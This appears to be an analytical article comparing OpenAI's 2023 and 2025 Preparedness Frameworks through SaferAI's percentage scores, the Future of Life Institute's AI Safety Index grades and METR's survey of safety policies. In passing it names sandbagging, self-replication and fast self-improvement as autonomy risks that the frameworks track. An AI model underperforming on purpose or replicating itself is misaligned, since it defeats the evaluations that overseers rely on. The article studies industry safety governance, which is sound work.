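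Analysts who compared the new text with the old one also disagreed about whether a promise is worth keeping in a policy when it has little effect on what the company does. Stein-Perlman was pleased that OpenAI had dropped the "unknown unknowns" category, partly because the company had ignored it anyway. Mowshowitz thought it was right to prepare for dangers nobody had identified, and wanted OpenAI to keep the category. Zhu, judging by the wording alone, counted the loss of promised access for outside researchers and governments as a weakening, although outside testing continued.

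Stein-Perlman's approach is better for predicting OpenAI's behaviour, because a promise protects nobody if the company ignores it. But the wording matters when judging how tightly the text binds OpenAI, since outsiders can only hold a company to promises that are still there. The wording has become more important since January 2026, when California began requiring large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the 2023 promise of independent audits had still been in force then, OpenAI might have had to keep it or risk breaking the law.

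## How did rating organisations score the framework?

No organisation has scored the 2023 and 2025 frameworks by the same method, so published scores cannot show whether OpenAI's obligations became stricter or weaker. They do show how the 2025 framework compares with other companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit SaferAI, gave it 33%, one percentage point below Anthropic's policy and above the median of 18%. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave OpenAI a C+ for safety frameworks, second only to Anthropic's B-.

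### How SaferAI reaches 33%

SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A mark of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps. SaferAI combines the marks, giving more weight to the criteria it considers more important. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

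| Dimension | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 38% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Overall | 33% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

These scores come from a paper that SaferAI revised in March 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July, so its current figures may differ.

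Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because other industries took decades to develop the practices it describes, so a score of 33% does not indicate failure as it would on an exam. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would still score only 51%.

OpenAI earned 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and 90% for its Board committee. It also got the highest mark of any company, 75%, for describing what its misuse safeguards must achieve. But it got 0% for internal audit, and it got 10% for its security standard because it doesn't say how strong its protection against theft has to be.

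### From clauses to a score

Risk identification is the simplest dimension to recalculate. It has three parts:

| Part | Weight | OpenAI's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 62.5% | 25.0 |
| Search for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 18.4% | 7.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 32.4 |

The mark for known risks is the average of the scores on two criteria. OpenAI got 75% for covering the main dangers in the research literature and 50% for explaining why it left others out.

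The mark for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm, combines three:

- 25% for publishing its risk models, with a weight of 40%, adds 10 points.
- 8.5% for its modelling method, also with a weight of 40%, adds 3.4 points.
- 25% for having outsiders validate the models, with a weight of 20%, adds 5 points.

The total of 32.4 rounds to 32%. Since each dimension is worth a quarter, risk identification contributes about 8 of OpenAI's 33 points.

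OpenAI scored highest of the twelve companies on known risks, even though it tracks fewer dangers than it did in 2023. Stelling and colleagues credited it for dividing autonomy into separate dangers, such as sandbagging and self-replication. At one point they call these "tracked subcategories", but they are Research Categories, for which OpenAI sets no thresholds. OpenAI also gained marks for its five criteria for tracking a danger, although the raters noted that it never explains why the excluded dangers fail them. The rewrite that removed persuasion and self-replication from the tracked list therefore also contributed to this high mark.

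The zero for unknown risks does reflect a weaker obligation. Stelling and colleagues say that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept its 2023 search for new categories of danger. Internal search makes up 70% of their criterion for unknown risks. If the 2023 search had earned 50% on that part, the score for risk identification would have risen by 7 points (50 × 0.7 × 0.2) and the overall score by 1.75.

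### Does a higher score reward detail or binding force?

SaferAI gives lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. But many of its criteria measure how fully a company describes or explains something, and some of these carry more weight than criteria about what the company must do.

| Criterion | Most it can add to the overall score | OpenAI's mark | 2025 text compared with 2023 |
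|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why risks are left out | 5 points | 50% | New criteria for tracking a danger |
| Searching for unknown risks | 5 points | 0% | Loosened |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 3.25 points | 25% or 50% | Tightened in some ways, loosened in others |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | 1.5 points | 90% | More detail, but a narrower duty to fine-tune |
| Testing at set intervals | 1.25 points | 0% | Loosened |
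| Risk culture, including safety drills | 0.8 points | 10% | Loosened |

A company can therefore raise its score more by explaining why it left out a danger than by promising to stop development. OpenAI got 90% for drawing out a model's abilities, the highest of the twelve companies, because it described several methods with "nuance and expertise". But in the same rewrite, it dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned copies of every model.

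The raters called the Critical threshold for self-improvement "especially good" because it includes a measurable speed, but it is much harder to reach than the 2023 threshold. SaferAI's method isn't designed to detect this change. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

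The marks also depend on judgement. For halting development, the raters put OpenAI among four companies with 50% in their discussion, but gave it 25% in the detailed table of results. Either mark is defensible, since it's unclear how far the order to halt binds OpenAI. This difference seems to be why OpenAI's score for risk analysis is 28% in one place and 25% in another, since it changes that score by 3.25 points. The paper also gives two scores for governance, 35% and 39%, partly because it marks OpenAI's use of outside auditors at 50% in one place and 75% in another. With inconsistencies of this size, OpenAI's one-point gap behind Anthropic means very little.

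### Can SaferAI's two ratings be compared?

SaferAI first rated OpenAI in October 2024, when the 2023 framework was in force. It called OpenAI's risk management "weak", according to a news article from that month, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The rating used a scale from 0 to 5, and SaferAI counted only scores above 4 as strong (*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*). It published its first ratings on a new percentage scale in July 2025 (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

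SaferAI's two ratings of OpenAI are hard to compare, mainly because SaferAI changed what it was rating. In 2024, it looked at everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers, and assessed how companies actually tested their models. Since 2025, it has scored only the frameworks, so an excellent system card could have raised OpenAI's first rating but not its second. The change of scale is a smaller problem, because one could convert marks out of five into percentages. A difference between the two ratings could come from OpenAI's new text, the new criteria, or the evidence SaferAI stopped counting.

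Stelling and colleagues list three changes since 2023 that lowered OpenAI's score: OpenAI stopped emphasizing unknown dangers, dropped the safety drills, and added the clause on rivals' weaker safeguards. This is evidence of loosening on those three points, but it doesn't show the net effect, because the raters don't list the changes that raised the score. There must have been some, such as the three kinds of claim about misuse added in 2025. The raters also don't mention that OpenAI used to test its models at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI now gets zero for how often it tests, while Anthropic gets full marks for a schedule based on both time and computing power.

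SaferAI could settle the question by applying its 65 criteria to the 2023 text. It has already traced how the changes Google DeepMind and xAI made to their frameworks during the study affected their scores. It intends to keep its method fixed, so it should be able to compare the 2025 framework with any Version 3.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute rates whole companies instead of documents. Its president, Max Tegmark, criticized the 2025 framework when it appeared. For the July 2026 edition of its ratings, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Safety frameworks are one area, so they make up a sixth of the overall grade. The others include current harms, governance,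 and preparation for existential risks.

Four editions have appeared so far. In the first, OpenAI was one of five companies graded D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum's coverage.

| Edition | Framework in force | Companies graded | OpenAI's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2023 | 6 | D+ or lower |
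| July 2025 | 2025 | 7 | C (2.10) |
| December 2025 | 2025 | 8 | C+ |
| July 2026 | 2025 | 9 | C (2.28) |

OpenAI's grade rose after it replaced its framework, but that doesn't mean the experts preferred the new text, because five of the six areas concern other matters, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks and whether employees can safely report problems. In 2026, the experts also considered lawsuits over suicides and companies' work for the military, which have little to do with either framework.

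OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in 2026 may not mean much either. The company scored 2.28, 0.02 short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the institute's scale, and the institute calls 2.28 a C+ in one passage of the same edition.

#### A better grade for the same text

The grade for safety frameworks alone is more relevant. It rose from a C in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* to a C+ in the summer 2026 edition. OpenAI didn't revise the Preparedness Framework between those editions, so something else must have raised the grade.

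One likely cause is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, just before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The 2026 edition mentions that OpenAI and four other companies had published or updated "fuller frameworks" as American and European legal deadlines approached. If the experts gave OpenAI credit for the new document, the C+ is not a grade for the Preparedness Framework alone.

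Because of the grading method, a change in grade could have other causes. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute doesn't publish their individual grades. If three experts had each given OpenAI a C (2.0) in this area and one then changed to a B (3.0), the average would rise to 2.33, enough for a C+. The institute does try to make its editions comparable. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, added two on current harms, and changed the panel mainly by adding one member.

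#### The reviewers' reasons

The experts' comments are more informative about the direction of change than their grades. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI had rolled back commitments in the 2025 framework, citing the clause on rivals' safeguards. The institute also listed OpenAI among four companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if they approached a dangerous limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that companies had weakened key commitments. The clause only indirectly supports the claim that OpenAI weakened or abandoned its pledge to pause, because it doesn't cancel the order to halt.

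Only the complaint about rivals concerns something that got worse. The other complaints are reasons for a low grade, but they apply to both versions. The reviewers objected that leadership can override the SAG, as it could in 2023. The institute wants OpenAI to remove that power, make its thresholds measurable, and commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

The index also covers conduct, so it can catch problems that can't be found by reading the framework. In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". SaferAI's current method takes each framework at face value, so it would miss this, as well as good practices that a company doesn't write down. Partly for this reason, SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the institute rates Google DeepMind higher.

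The two ratings are not fully independent, however. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own panel did the grading. Both ranked OpenAI second, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the ratings were independent.

### What a survey without scores can establish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve companies' policies, including the 2025 framework, have in common, but does not score them. METR has a stake in the subject because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

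A survey like this can show whether a provision is standard or unusual. If several developers have made a commitment, others will find it harder to argue that it is impractical. Readers can also check a description against the text more easily than they can check a score of 25%, and they don't have to accept anyone's view of which provisions matter most.

But a list of shared elements can't show how demanding each one is. Both versions of OpenAI's framework set capability thresholds, require extra security for dangerous models, and say when development must stop. A survey that checked only for these three elements would get the same answers for both versions, even though they differ in how strict they are on each.

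Readers also can't learn much about change over time from a survey of current policies unless it includes older versions. METR's list has the second version of OpenAI's framework but not the first. It has version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.
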